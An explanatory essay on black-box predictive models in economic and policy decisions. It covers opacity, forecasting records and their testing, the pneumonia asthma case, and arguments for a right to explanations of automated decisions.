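# Explaining black-box predictions to the public in economic and policy decisions

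## What does it mean that a model's maker does not know why it predicts what it does?

A predictive model is a rule, usually a computer program, that uses known facts to estimate something not yet known. Central banks use such models to forecast inflation and unemployment, lenders to estimate whether an applicant will repay, and public agencies to decide which benefit claims to check. Older models often fitted on a single page. Many newer ones contain thousands or even billions of numbers, which a computer has repeatedly adjusted to fit past data. Such a model can have a good record even if the people who built it cannot say why it gave a particular answer.

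A finance minister who raises taxes because of a forecast, or a bank that refuses a mortgage because of a risk score, will face people who want to know why. If the forecast or score came from a black box, the minister or bank will have little to say in reply. A black box is a model whose outputs people can compute and test, but for which nobody can give a short, true account of why it produced a given output. Its makers know a great deal about it but lack this particular kind of explanation.

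### How a procedure finds a rule

Makers of models use the word "training" for the search for a rule, and it starts from past cases in which the outcome is already known. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes one such search from his years as a statistical consultant. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead, early enough for a useful health warning. Each day in a seven-year record was a case. It had an outcome, the next day's ozone level, and more than 450 predictors, which are the input variables of a model: temperature, humidity, wind speed and so on, some of them from several days back. The project used the first five years to find a rule and the last two to test it. (It failed. The rule gave too many false alarms.)

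The maker then has to define what makes a rule bad. For quantities such as ozone or unemployment the common choice is the mean squared error: take the gap between the rule's estimate and the real outcome in every past case, square it, and average the squares. With n cases, predictors xᵢ, outcomes yᵢ and a rule f, that is

error = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Squaring stops overestimates from cancelling underestimates, and it makes one miss of two points cost as much as four misses of one point.

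The maker also picks a family of rules to search, such as all straight-line formulas in certain predictors. The computer then adjusts the numbers in the rule to reduce the error, and stops when no further adjustment helps or when it reaches a limit the maker has set. The numbers it ends with are the model. Nobody wrote them, and each is there only because it helped reduce the error on the past cases.

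### Two forecasters of unemployment

Suppose a labour ministry wants to forecast how many percentage points the unemployment rate will rise over the coming year. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Its simplest option uses two predictors, both measured over the past three months: the percentage rise in new claims for unemployment benefit and the percentage fall in job vacancies. Training on a few decades of monthly data yields two coefficients:

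forecast rise = 0.04 × (rise in claims) + 0.03 × (fall in vacancies)

If claims have risen by 10% and vacancies have fallen by 20%, the forecast is 0.4 + 0.6, or 1.0 point. A minister who asks why can be told in one sentence that falling vacancies account for 0.6 of it and rising claims for 0.4. That explanation is complete, and it also applies to other months, since an extra 1% on claims always adds 0.04, whatever happens to vacancies.

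Suppose the ministry's statisticians also train a model that adds up the outputs of 500 small decision trees, using a hundred predictors. A decision tree is a branching series of yes–no questions that ends in a number. The first question might be whether claims rose by more than 12%, and the next, if they did, whether vacancies fell by more than 5%. Each tree here has seven questions and eight end values. If a tree branches evenly, each month's data pass through three questions to reach a value.

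The procedure builds the trees one after another. It starts by forecasting the average rise, say 0.1 points, for every past month. If unemployment actually rose by 1.5 points after one of those months, the forecast is 1.4 points short. The computer then searches all the predictors and possible cut-offs for the yes–no question that best separates months with large shortfalls from months with small ones. It splits each group again in the same way until it has eight groups. Suppose our month lands in a group whose average shortfall is 0.8 points. The procedure adds only a small fraction of that, say a tenth, to the forecast for every month in the group. Our month's forecast is now 0.18 points, and the remaining shortfall is 1.32. The procedure builds the next tree in the same way from the remaining shortfalls, and continues until it has built 500 trees.

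Practitioners call this gradient boosting. It was by far the most common type of model in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), accounting for 32% of reported uses. The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, carried out this survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms.

The finished model consists of 3,500 questions and the 4,000 end values they lead to. Its maker can trace every step. For this month's forecast, a printout would list 1,500 questions with their answers, then 500 end values and their sum. The printout would be complete and accurate, but useless to the minister because no one can hold that much in mind. The obvious ways of shortening it make it inaccurate. "Rising claims drove the forecast" may hold for some trees and fail for others, because the same rise in claims can add a lot to the sum when vacancies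 are falling and almost nothing when they are not. One more percentage point on claims might change nothing, or it might cross the cut-off in thirty trees at once, so this model has no counterpart to the single figure of 0.04.

The maker of the 500 trees knows which data went in, which error the procedure had to reduce, how the procedure works, and how large the error was in months the procedure never used. Those separate months are needed because a model with this many adjustable numbers can match its training data very closely and still forecast badly. But the maker does not have a short and true reason for the 1.0. The effect of a change in one predictor is also harder to work out. With the two-coefficient rule, anyone can calculate without a computer that a 60% jump in claims would add 2.4 points to the forecast. With the trees, someone would have to run them to find out, and the answer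 would hold only for that one setting of the other ninety-nine predictors.

Philosophers have argued over whether "opaque" is the right word for this. *On the opacity of deep neural networks* (2024), about models that pass their inputs through many layers of simple arithmetic, says that in one sense these networks are not opaque. That seems right, since every operation can be inspected. The paper distinguishes opacity of inference, which concerns how an output comes from the inputs, from opacity of training, which concerns how the data produced the model. The boosted trees have both kinds. Tree 212 tests whether claims are above 12% rather than 11% because 12% lowered the leftover error a little more, given the 211 trees before it. Knowing this doesn't help someone who wants to understand the forecast.

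### Secrecy, training and complexity

People who receive a model's output often face further obstacles unrelated to how many numbers the model contains. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) is the standard account. Burrell defines opacity from the perspective of someone who receives an output but has little concrete sense of how or why the model produced it, and she traces this opacity to three sources.

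One source of opacity is secrecy. A lender may keep its scoring formula from competitors, or a tax authority may hide its fraud rules so that fraudsters cannot work around them. Another is lack of technical training. Most people cannot read code or a table of coefficients, so the ministry's two-coefficient formula would be opaque to many of the citizens it concerns. The third is complexity. The procedure fits a very large number of quantities at once, which does not match the way people reason.

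Disclosure ends secrecy, but it does not by itself give people the training to understand a model, and it does not make the model less complex. A journalist or an auditor with the right skills could read a published model on other people's behalf. If the ministry put all 4,000 end values on its website, though, even an expert would be in the same position as the maker, able to trace a prediction in full but not to give a short reason for it. Outsiders could still run the model themselves and look for mistakes, but a successful test would not explain why the model gave a certain output.

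Someone who built a model in-house has the code and the skills, so only complexity, among Burrell's three sources of opacity, can keep them from knowing why the model predicts what it does. An institution that buys its model from a supplier may face all three.

### Modelling how data arise, and modelling only to predict

Breiman's essay gives the classic defence of building a rule that nobody can summarise. He describes nature itself as a black box that takes in predictors and produces outcomes through some unseen process. Statisticians want to use the data to predict future outcomes and to learn how nature links them to the predictors.

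Statisticians in what Breiman calls the data modelling culture start by assuming a mechanism, in which the outcome is a stated function of the predictors plus random noise, with a few unknown parameters. They estimate the parameters, check whether the fit is acceptable and draw conclusions from the estimates. Those in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the mechanism as complex and unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and judge it by its accuracy. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2%, including himself, to the second. An economist in the data modelling culture would begin the unemployment forecast with an account of how firms shed staff and how workers look for jobs, which the builder of the 500 trees does not need.

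Breiman's success story comes from chemistry. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which of thousands of compounds contained chlorine, but a trained chemist needed a great deal of time to work this out from the measurements. Breiman trained a decision tree on 25,000 known compounds and tested it on another 5,000. It was right for 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without. The tree drew on 1,500 yes–no questions based on research into how chlorine shows up in the measurements. So even here the makers used knowledge of the subject, though they did not have to assume a formula for how the data arose.

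Breiman argues that giving up a readable formula loses less understanding of the world than people think, because conclusions from a fitted model are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". He recalls a study that tested whether a university paid women less by relating staff salaries to 25 other variables, including gender. The gender coefficient was statistically significant, and people accepted it as strong evidence of discrimination. Hardly anyone had asked whether the data could answer the question, or whether a straight-line formula suited them. In his own simulation with seven predictors, the standard checks did not reject a straight-line model until the true relation was extremely curved. Two competent statisticians can therefore fit different formulas to the same data, pass the same checks and reach conflicting conclusions about the world.

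Breiman picked these examples to make a case, and a careful data modeller would say they show bad practice more than a bad approach. Still, the point about mechanisms applies to the ministry's formula. Its maker can say precisely why the formula gives 1.0, but can't tell from the 0.03 whether falling vacancies cause unemployment or merely tend to come before it.

Since Breiman wrote, "black box" has come to refer usually to the model. A forecaster who uses the 500 trees therefore has two black boxes. One is the economy, whose workings remain as uncertain as before, and the other is the model, which anyone with access can inspect but no one can summarize.

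### Four questions inside "why?"

A person who asks why a model said what it said may be asking any of several things. Suppose the ministry acts on its forecast and extends unemployment benefit by 13 weeks. A critic's "why?" could mean:

- What in the inputs moved this output? The answer concerns the model: which predictors raised the forecast, and by how much.
- Why does the pattern hold in the world? The answer concerns the economy. Dismissed workers file claims some weeks before they appear in the unemployment figures, for example.
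- Why did the ministry adopt this model? The answer concerns its test record, the alternatives, and what mistakes would cost.
- Why should people accept the decision? The answer concerns the law, the budget, who gains, who pays, and what else the ministry could have done with the money.

The questions about the inputs and about the world call for an explanation. In the narrow sense that matters most for black boxes, an explanation is an account of what led a model to a given output. The questions about adopting the model and accepting the decision need a justification, meaning reasons that bear on whether anyone should use the model or whether a decision based on it is right.

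Being able to answer one of these questions does not guarantee being able to answer another. With the two-coefficient formula, the ministry can explain exactly how the inputs produce the prediction and still be unable to explain what happens in the world. With the trees, it may struggle to explain the role of the inputs but have a good reason for using the model, such as a smaller error than the formula's over ten years of test data. Whoever chose the model presumably had reasons, which can be written down and debated however complicated the model is. A ministry that cannot say why it uses the trees therefore cannot excuse itself by calling them a black box.

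Even a good explanation of a decision does not justify it. "Your income and your existing debts lowered your score" may be a true account of a credit model's output, but the refusal may still be unfair, or the model may be a poor one. *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of an FCA report on good and bad practice, reports that one of the British regulator's concerns is that some firms concentrate on explaining how a model works when they should be showing that it leads to good outcomes for customers.

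Explanation and justification are related. If an explanation shows that a forecast jumped because someone typed an extra zero in a vacancy figure, that is a good reason not to act on the forecast. But the explanation justifies that decision only with a further premise, in this case that governments should not spend public money because of a typing error.

Persuading people means getting them to accept a prediction or decision, whether or not the reasons given are good. The ministry might publish a clear chart of falling vacancies next to rising unemployment, and the public might find it convincing. If the chart would have convinced them equally well even if the model's trees had barely used vacancies, or if the model had failed its tests, then it has persuaded them without explaining or justifying anything. Good reasons can persuade too, and officials can reasonably hope they will, but the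 public's acceptance is not evidence that the reasons were good.

### How well institutions say they understand their models

Some evidence, mostly from British finance, shows how well institutions think they understand the AI they use. The Bank of England and the FCA received replies from 118 firms in their 2024 survey. Of the firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% said they had only "partial understanding" of the AI technologies in their operations, and 34% claimed "complete understanding". The survey report attributes the shortfall largely to models bought from other companies, which firms understood less completely than those they had developed themselves.

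Much of what the firms reported therefore looks like Burrell's secrecy, or at least a lack of access, which better contracts could reduce. The claims of complete understanding also need care, because they are firms' descriptions of themselves in a sector where sums of trees are the most common kind of model. Some of the 34% may use only simple models. For the rest, "complete understanding" probably means knowing the data, the method and the test results, since a sum of hundreds of trees does not provide a short, true reason for each output. Most firms at least try to get closer to such a reason. 81% of those using AI applied some explanation method, and 64% used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its predictors.

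The Bank of England published a later edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding to oversee systems they had built in-house, while 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. These figures do not show whether understanding has improved since 2024, because they measure how many firms rely on technical understanding, not whether firms rate that understanding as partial or complete. The sample has also changed. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a legal publisher's round-up, 196 firms responded, but most of the detailed findings describe only the 105 that completed the full survey, not the whole sector.

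The gap between in-house and bought-in systems is still wide enough to take seriously, particularly as outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, meaning those with the largest consequences. Legal 500 adds that 81% of firms relied on vendor assurances and contract terms for these supplied systems. A firm in that position may lack even what the maker of the 500 trees could take for granted. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a forum of regulators and industry members, record worries that firms know little about how a supplier's model works, when it will change and whether its performance has shifted, and that updates arrive at short notice.

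Some banks and insurers now doubt that even experts can realistically expect to understand how a complex model reaches its outputs. The Bank of England held three roundtables with such firms in late 2025. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants thought the usual emphasis on how a model's inputs lead to its outputs was no longer tenable, or no longer fully effective, for increasingly complex models. Several suggested that firms should put more weight on testing, monitoring, and limits on the effects a system's outputs can have. On that view, a firm that cannot explain an output would defend its use of the model mainly by citing the model's past performance.

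## Is a good forecasting record enough to act on?

A ministry or bank that cannot explain why its model gave a certain output can usually still report how often the model has been right. Some philosophers and economists think this track record matters more than an explanation, and they take much of their evidence from medicine.

### Results without mechanisms

Patients have benefited from drugs that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for about half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Faith in an explanation has sometimes hurt patients. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this plausible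 theory was false.

The philosopher Alex John London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to diagnose and predict, and underestimate statistical methods. In 2019 he argued more generally that where people know little about the causes at work, careful testing of results matters more than being able to explain them. A hospital that turns down the more accurate of two models because nobody can interpret it will miss illnesses it could have caught. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that preferring interpretable models is a "lethal prejudice". It argues in part that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot, and that extra accuracy helps patients only if clinicians use the system.

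In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) use reliabilism to defend relying on a model's results. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. People were justified in trusting their eyes before anyone understood optics. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a model is reliable is justified in believing its output without knowing how the model works.

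The argument concerns belief, and a justified belief does not always justify an action. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, though they find some of the argument compelling. A doctor may be justified in believing that a patient has a 20% chance of dying within a year and still not know whether to operate. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma list among their critics' common worries that reliability might be necessary but not sufficient for trust.

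*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) estimates the value of predictive algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education by calculating their benefit per dollar of net public cost. The ratio was infinite in every case, because the algorithms produced large benefits at no net cost. Even so, the paper recommends more research and careful evaluation, and says the figures do not necessarily mean that governments should expand these programmes.

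### Umbrellas and rain dances

How much a good prediction helps depends on the decision. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) imagine one policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought, and another deciding whether to take an umbrella to work after seeing clouds. The umbrella decision requires only the chance of rain, but the policymaker facing the drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which even a perfect weather forecast would not reveal.

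They express the difference in a formula. Call the action X₀, the outcome Y and the payoff π. The effect of a little more action on the payoff is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is what the action is worth directly, and its size depends on Y. An umbrella is worth a lot in heavy rain and nothing in sunshine, so working out this term takes a prediction. The part in brackets multiplies how much the outcome matters by how much the action changes the outcome, and working that out takes causal knowledge. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so for them the bracket is zero. For the rain dance the first term is zero, because the dance is of no use unless it brings rain. (The example ignores the dancers' fee.)

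The labour ministry from the earlier example faces decisions of both kinds. To decide whether to hire temporary clerks for a wave of benefit claims, it mostly needs a good forecast, because the clerks will not change the unemployment rate. But before it pays firms to keep their workers, it needs to know how many jobs the payments would save, and its 500 trees may contain no information about that even if they forecast unemployment very well.

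Kleinberg and colleagues also give a real example of an umbrella problem. A hip or knee replacement costs about $15,000 and takes months to recover from, so a patient who dies within the year gets little benefit from it. The researchers trained a model on 65,395 of the 98,090 patients who had one of these operations in 2010 under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, and tested it on the rest. The model used 3,305 predictors from earlier insurance claims. About 4% of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. Leaving out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself may have caused, keeps this close to a pure prediction problem.

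Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that giving those operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk would avoid 10,512 futile procedures a year and free $158 million for people who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would not have died, about 3.7 for every futile procedure avoided. People still have to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, because the model only estimates the risks.

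A less accurate model can be more useful for purposes other than forecasting. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) compares a model that predicts which countries will escape poverty with one that identifies how countries develop. Only the second helps a government bring about development that would not otherwise have happened.

### From a probability to a decision

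Suppose a model tells a finance ministry that the chance of a recession next year is 0.3. The ministry could act now at a cost of 2 billion, which it pays whether or not the recession comes. If the recession does come, the action averts a loss of 10 billion. (These figures are invented.) Acting makes sense when the expected saving exceeds the cost:

probability × loss averted > cost

or, dividing both sides by the loss averted,

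probability > cost / loss averted

The threshold here is 2/10, or 0.2. The forecast is above it, so the ministry should act, spending 2 billion for an expected saving of 3 billion. If the model and its forecast stayed the same but the action averted only 5 billion, the threshold would rise to 2/5, or 0.4, and the expected saving would fall to 1.5 billion, so the ministry should wait.

A forecast alone is not enough to decide whether to act, so a minister who justifies acting by citing only the model leaves out most of the reasoning. The ministry needs the cost of acting, which comes from the budget office, and an estimate of the loss that acting would avert. That estimate is a causal claim about what the action would do in a recession, and the model's record at forecasting recessions is no evidence for it. The ministry must also decide whose losses to count.

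In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues make a similar point about bail in the United States, where judges decide whether to jail or release people awaiting trial. They found that algorithmic predictions could reduce every category of crime and the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. But they say these gains depend on being clear about how a prediction leads to a decision and which consequences count.

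The rule also assumes that the 0.3 is accurate. Forecasters call a model calibrated if its probabilities match how often recessions follow, so that recessions follow about 30% of its 0.3 forecasts. Suppose recessions have followed only 15% of those forecasts. The expected saving from the better remedy is then 1.5 billion instead of 3 billion, and the ministry should again wait. A long enough forecasting record can reveal this kind of error.

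### How little a short record proves

Recessions are rare, so luck plays a large part in a forecaster's record of predicting them. The United States had eight between 1969 and 2020. A forecaster who called seven of them correctly would have a hit rate of 87.5%, but their true hit rate, measured over a very long run, could be quite different.

Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95% interval. Its lower end is the true hit rate at which seven or more hits in eight would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is about 47%. Its upper end is the rate at which seven or fewer hits would be equally unlikely, which is 99.7%. The record is therefore consistent with any forecaster from one who misses half of all recessions to one who is nearly infallible. If the forecaster had called 70 out of 80, the interval would shrink to roughly 78% to 94%, but at the rate recessions occur in the United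 States, 80 of them would take about 500 years.

A good record is weaker evidence when the forecaster was picked from many because of it. Someone who tossed a coin before each of eight recessions would have about a 3.5% chance of calling at least seven correctly. Among thirty such coin-tossers, one on average would have a record that good, and that is the one people would hear about. A hit rate also leaves out false alarms, so a model that predicts a recession every year would score eight out of eight.

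The analogy with medicine is weaker for rare events such as national recessions. A drug trial can enrol thousands of patients, and a large lender sees thousands of loans repaid or not repaid each year, so the record can become strong evidence within a few years. A recession model may go out of use before there have been enough recessions to judge it.

### Testing a forecasting record

A model can also appear to have a long forecasting record when it only matches its training data closely. Such a match is little evidence that it forecasts well, so the labour ministry's statisticians measured the error of their trees on months kept out of training. Liang describes a way to do this when data are scarce. The maker splits the data into, say, five parts, trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. The average of the five errors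 estimates the model's error on new cases of the same kind.

Economic forecasts need a stricter test. If a model is trained on data from 2010 and then tested on 2009, its training data includes the aftermath of the financial crisis it is supposed to forecast. So a careful tester trains the model on everything up to a certain month, makes one forecast, adds the next month of data and trains it again.

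The tester should also use the figures that forecasters had at the time, because revised data gives a model information that no real forecaster had. US statisticians first reported that GDP had shrunk by 1.4% in the first quarter of 2022. They revised this to 1.5% a month later and to 1.6% a month after that. These revisions are small, but some series change many times over the years. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, count an average of 13 revisions to each monthly US payroll figure since 2000.

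Finally, a model's error is hard to judge without comparing it with the error of a simple rule. For inflation, the usual rule is a random walk, which assumes that nothing will change. If inflation is 3% today, the forecast is 3%. Agyekum and Obese cite a well-known result from 2001 in which this rule did at least as well between 1984 and 2000 as several versions of the Phillips curve, the traditional link between unemployment and inflation. In its forecasting form, the Phillips curve predicts future inflation from current inflation and the gap between unemployment and its recent average.

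Their own preprint applies all these precautions to eight models of US inflation. They retrained each model every month and collected just over 200 forecasts at each of three forecast horizons, starting in 2007. The table gives the root mean squared errors, in percentage points of inflation, on data as first published.

| Model | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
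| No change (random walk) | 0.81 | 1.29 | 2.14 |
| Straight line, current inflation only | 0.83 | 1.38 | 2.01 |
| Phillips curve | 0.84 | 1.40 | 1.94 |
| Straight-line formula, nine predictors | 0.97 | 1.73 | 2.17 |
| Random forest (average of many trees) | 0.92 | 1.28 | 1.91 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.30 |
| Elastic net (formula with shrunken coefficients) | 0.91 | 1.49 | 2.00 |
| Support vector regression (flexible curve) | 1.12 | 1.42 | 1.68 |

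Three months ahead, no method is more accurate than assuming no change. Gradient boosting has the smallest error at six and twelve months, and at twelve months its error is about a third lower than the Phillips curve's.

Agyekum and Obese then used the Diebold–Mariano test to check whether such gaps could be luck. The test compares two models' squared errors month by month and estimates how often a difference this large would appear if the models were equally good. They compared each of the four machine-learning models with the Phillips curve at each distance, for twelve tests in total. Only gradient boosting at six months passed the lenient 10% threshold, with a probability of 9.7%. Twelve tests at that threshold would produce about one pass by chance.

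The large gap at twelve months did not pass the test, with a probability of 22%. It is based on 204 forecasts, but each covers a year and overlaps with its neighbours, so together they span only about 17 separate years. The inflation surge that began in 2021 also dominates the errors. Gradient boosting may really be better at forecasting twelve months ahead, but the record is too short to establish this.

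The choice of data affected some models more than others. The straight-line formula with nine predictors had a twelve-month error of 1.78 on revised data, better than both the Phillips curve and the no-change rule, but its error was 2.17 on first-published data, worse than both. Gradient boosting did slightly better on first-published data than on revised data, so its lead is not explained by access to later revisions. None of these shifts was statistically reliable.

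An average can also hide how a model performs when accuracy matters most. When inflation peaked at 8.98% in 2022, the forecasts that all eight models had made three months earlier were too low. The no-change rule was too low by 0.42 percentage points, gradient boosting by 1.07 and the random forest by 1.69. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot forecast inflation above the highest rate in that data.

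### When a good record misleads

Even a long, properly tested record is evidence about the conditions in which the forecasts were made, and a new policy can change those conditions. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in economic data depend on how people respond to the policies they expect, so a change of policy can break the pattern. The standard example of this argument, known as the Lucas critique, is the Phillips curve. If low unemployment has gone along with higher inflation, a government may try to raise employment by tolerating more inflation. But once firms and workers expect higher inflation, they build it into prices and wages, and the extra jobs disappear.

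The labour ministry could run into this problem with its simple formula, which adds 0.04 points to forecast unemployment for every 1% rise in benefit claims. That figure comes from data collected under the old benefit rules. Suppose the ministry extends benefits by 13 weeks, and people who would not have bothered to claim before now do so. If claims rise by 10% only for this reason, the forecast goes up by 0.4 points although nobody else has lost a job. Tests on past data could not have revealed the problem because the new rules did not exist then. The same can happen to models that select individuals. Kleinberg and colleagues mention that people change their behaviour when regulators or police change the algorithms they use to choose whom to monitor. Later audits may reveal the loss of accuracy, but only after officials have acted on some bad predictions.

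Forecasts can also alter their own outcomes. If a model warns of a recession and the government spends money and prevents it, a simple count of correct forecasts treats the warning as a false alarm, even though it was useful. One question about the unfulfilled warnings of an American recession after 2022 is whether they helped prevent it. The same count would reward a public forecast that a bank will fail, even if the forecast caused the failure by prompting depositors to withdraw their money.

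Scoring the recession warning fairly requires estimating what would have happened if the government had done nothing. Individual decisions raise the same difficulty. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a court never finds out what a defendant it jailed would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore stress in their bail study the need for careful estimates of what would have happened under other decisions. Without them, a model's record covers only the applicants who received loans or the defendants who were released.

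A model can also be accurate about the wrong thing. It needs a number to predict, and what a government cares about is often hard to express as a number. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of a researcher who wants to predict how hard governments work on their reputation and uses the number of articles on official websites as a proxy. A model might predict that number almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to effort, because an office that publishes many articles may do little else for its reputation.

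### The pneumonia model

The best-known case of a misleading target comes from the mid-1990s, when a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and save money by treating the others as outpatients, who would also avoid the dangers of a hospital stay. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the case.

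The most accurate models were neural networks. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of patients, a neural network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted predictors. On another set, the lead was only about 0.02.

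The project also tried a method that produces readable rules. It was less accurate, but the researchers noticed that one of its rules linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This made no medical sense, but it was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

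A model that used asthmatics' lower death rate to decide whom to admit would have recommended sending them home, without the care that had kept them alive. Testing the model on unseen patients would not have revealed the danger. Those patients had received the same care, so treating asthma as a sign of lower risk would have made the model more accurate for them too. The model predicted death under the treatment patients actually received, but doctors needed to know the risk to patients who were not admitted.

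The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned this pattern too, because the rule-based method had. They knew several ways to repair the networks, such as leaving out the asthma predictor or retraining without asthmatic patients. They still rejected them, because they could not inspect them for other patterns that needed repair. For example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk because pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment. The researchers used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them correct it by changing the weight on asthma.

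Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. It again showed the dangerous asthma pattern, which the researchers had found with readable models in the 1990s. It also showed two similar patterns that the earlier models had not led them to: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more intensive care explains these patterns too.

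People who favour acting on a tested record can fairly reply that the neural network was right about the risk of death under normal care, which is what its data recorded. Doctors could have used it to find patients who needed more help than they were getting. The mistake would have been to use it for a decision on which nobody had tested it. On this view, the remedy is to test a model on one specific task and approve it only for that task.

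For pneumonia, though, the task was to decide which patients to send home. Testing a model on that decision would mean sending home some patients whom doctors would otherwise have admitted, and Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care just to collect better data is usually unethical. The project hoped to test its models in a clinical trial, but the researchers rejected the neural networks because they feared for the patients in it.

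## Why would people be owed reasons as well as accurate results?

Some people affected by a model want an explanation of its results as well as proof that it works. In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to improve its schools by identifying poorly performing teachers, some of whom the city then fired. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

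Bax evidently thought the city owed her colleagues more than evidence that the measure was accurate. A reliabilist might answer that such evidence was enough. Philosophers and economists have offered four main arguments for Bax's view, which differ over who can demand reasons and what those reasons should cover.

### Planning and contesting mistakes

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) treats rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. On this view, a limit counts as a right only if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes a tolerable burden.

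People would be owed reasons because of their interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them under existing rules. Someone who hopes to get a mortgage in five years needs to know what lenders look for. Someone refused by mistake needs to know enough to challenge the refusal, and citizens who want a say in a new rule need to know why officials favour it. This argument applies only to hierarchical institutions, public or private, that people cannot realistically avoid.

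Evidence of a mistake may not be enough for people to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people with the same limited evidence would not have known what to do with it. They would have needed the employers' reasons for thinking the test was relevant to the job.

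This right does not require a full account of how a model reached a particular result. To plan, people need to know the general rules and what tends to bring about the outcome the rules reward, such as repaying a loan. To contest a decision, they need to know the rule and the reasons for applying it. Vredenburgh calls these reasons "normative explanations", but they are justifications.

An Australian case shows how useful it can be to know the general rule behind a decision. The government used an algorithm to detect welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. Imagine a seasonal worker who earned $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and claimed benefits only while out of work. The algorithm would credit her with $1,000 in every fortnight, so she could receive a debt notice for benefits she was entitled to. Once campaigners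 had publicised the method, people could correct this kind of mistake without a detailed explanation of their own case.

Cordasco and Véliz raise the most serious objection. To be useful for self-advocacy, an explanation must be true and open to independent checking. They argue that these demands conflict with accuracy in decisions where the criteria have to be discovered along the way, whether a person or an AI is deciding. For example, an employer choosing a manager may recognise a good candidate without being able to list in advance everything that makes someone good. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to detailed explanations, though legality, fairness or trust may require them in some cases. The objection applies less to a benefits office, because the law sets out in advance who qualifies.

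### What the powerful owe the public

Vredenburgh's right belongs to individuals. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues instead for a duty to the whole political community. Lazar defines power as one-way control: A can shape B's prospects, options or attitudes, and B cannot do the same to A. The argument has three premises:

1. Except in extreme cases, power is permissible only if its holders use it within proper limits and procedures, and have the right to use it, typically because the people subject to it have authorised them.
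2. These conditions require publicity, which means that reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether the conditions hold.
3. Publicity requires the powerful to explain their decisions, including the computer models behind them.

To support the second premise, Lazar imagines a state that always uses its power for good ends but keeps citizens from knowing whether it follows the rules. Its citizens could not hold it to account, and they would lose the standing that comes from being able to set limits on the people who govern them.

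Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, reports a similar argument by Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari (2024). They argue that a decision fails a basic test of democratic legitimacy if the authorities cannot connect it to the relevant facts and rules in a way that those affected can follow. Abiri adds that good performance does not confer authority. Social media companies gave far more people a way to speak in public, but the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules.

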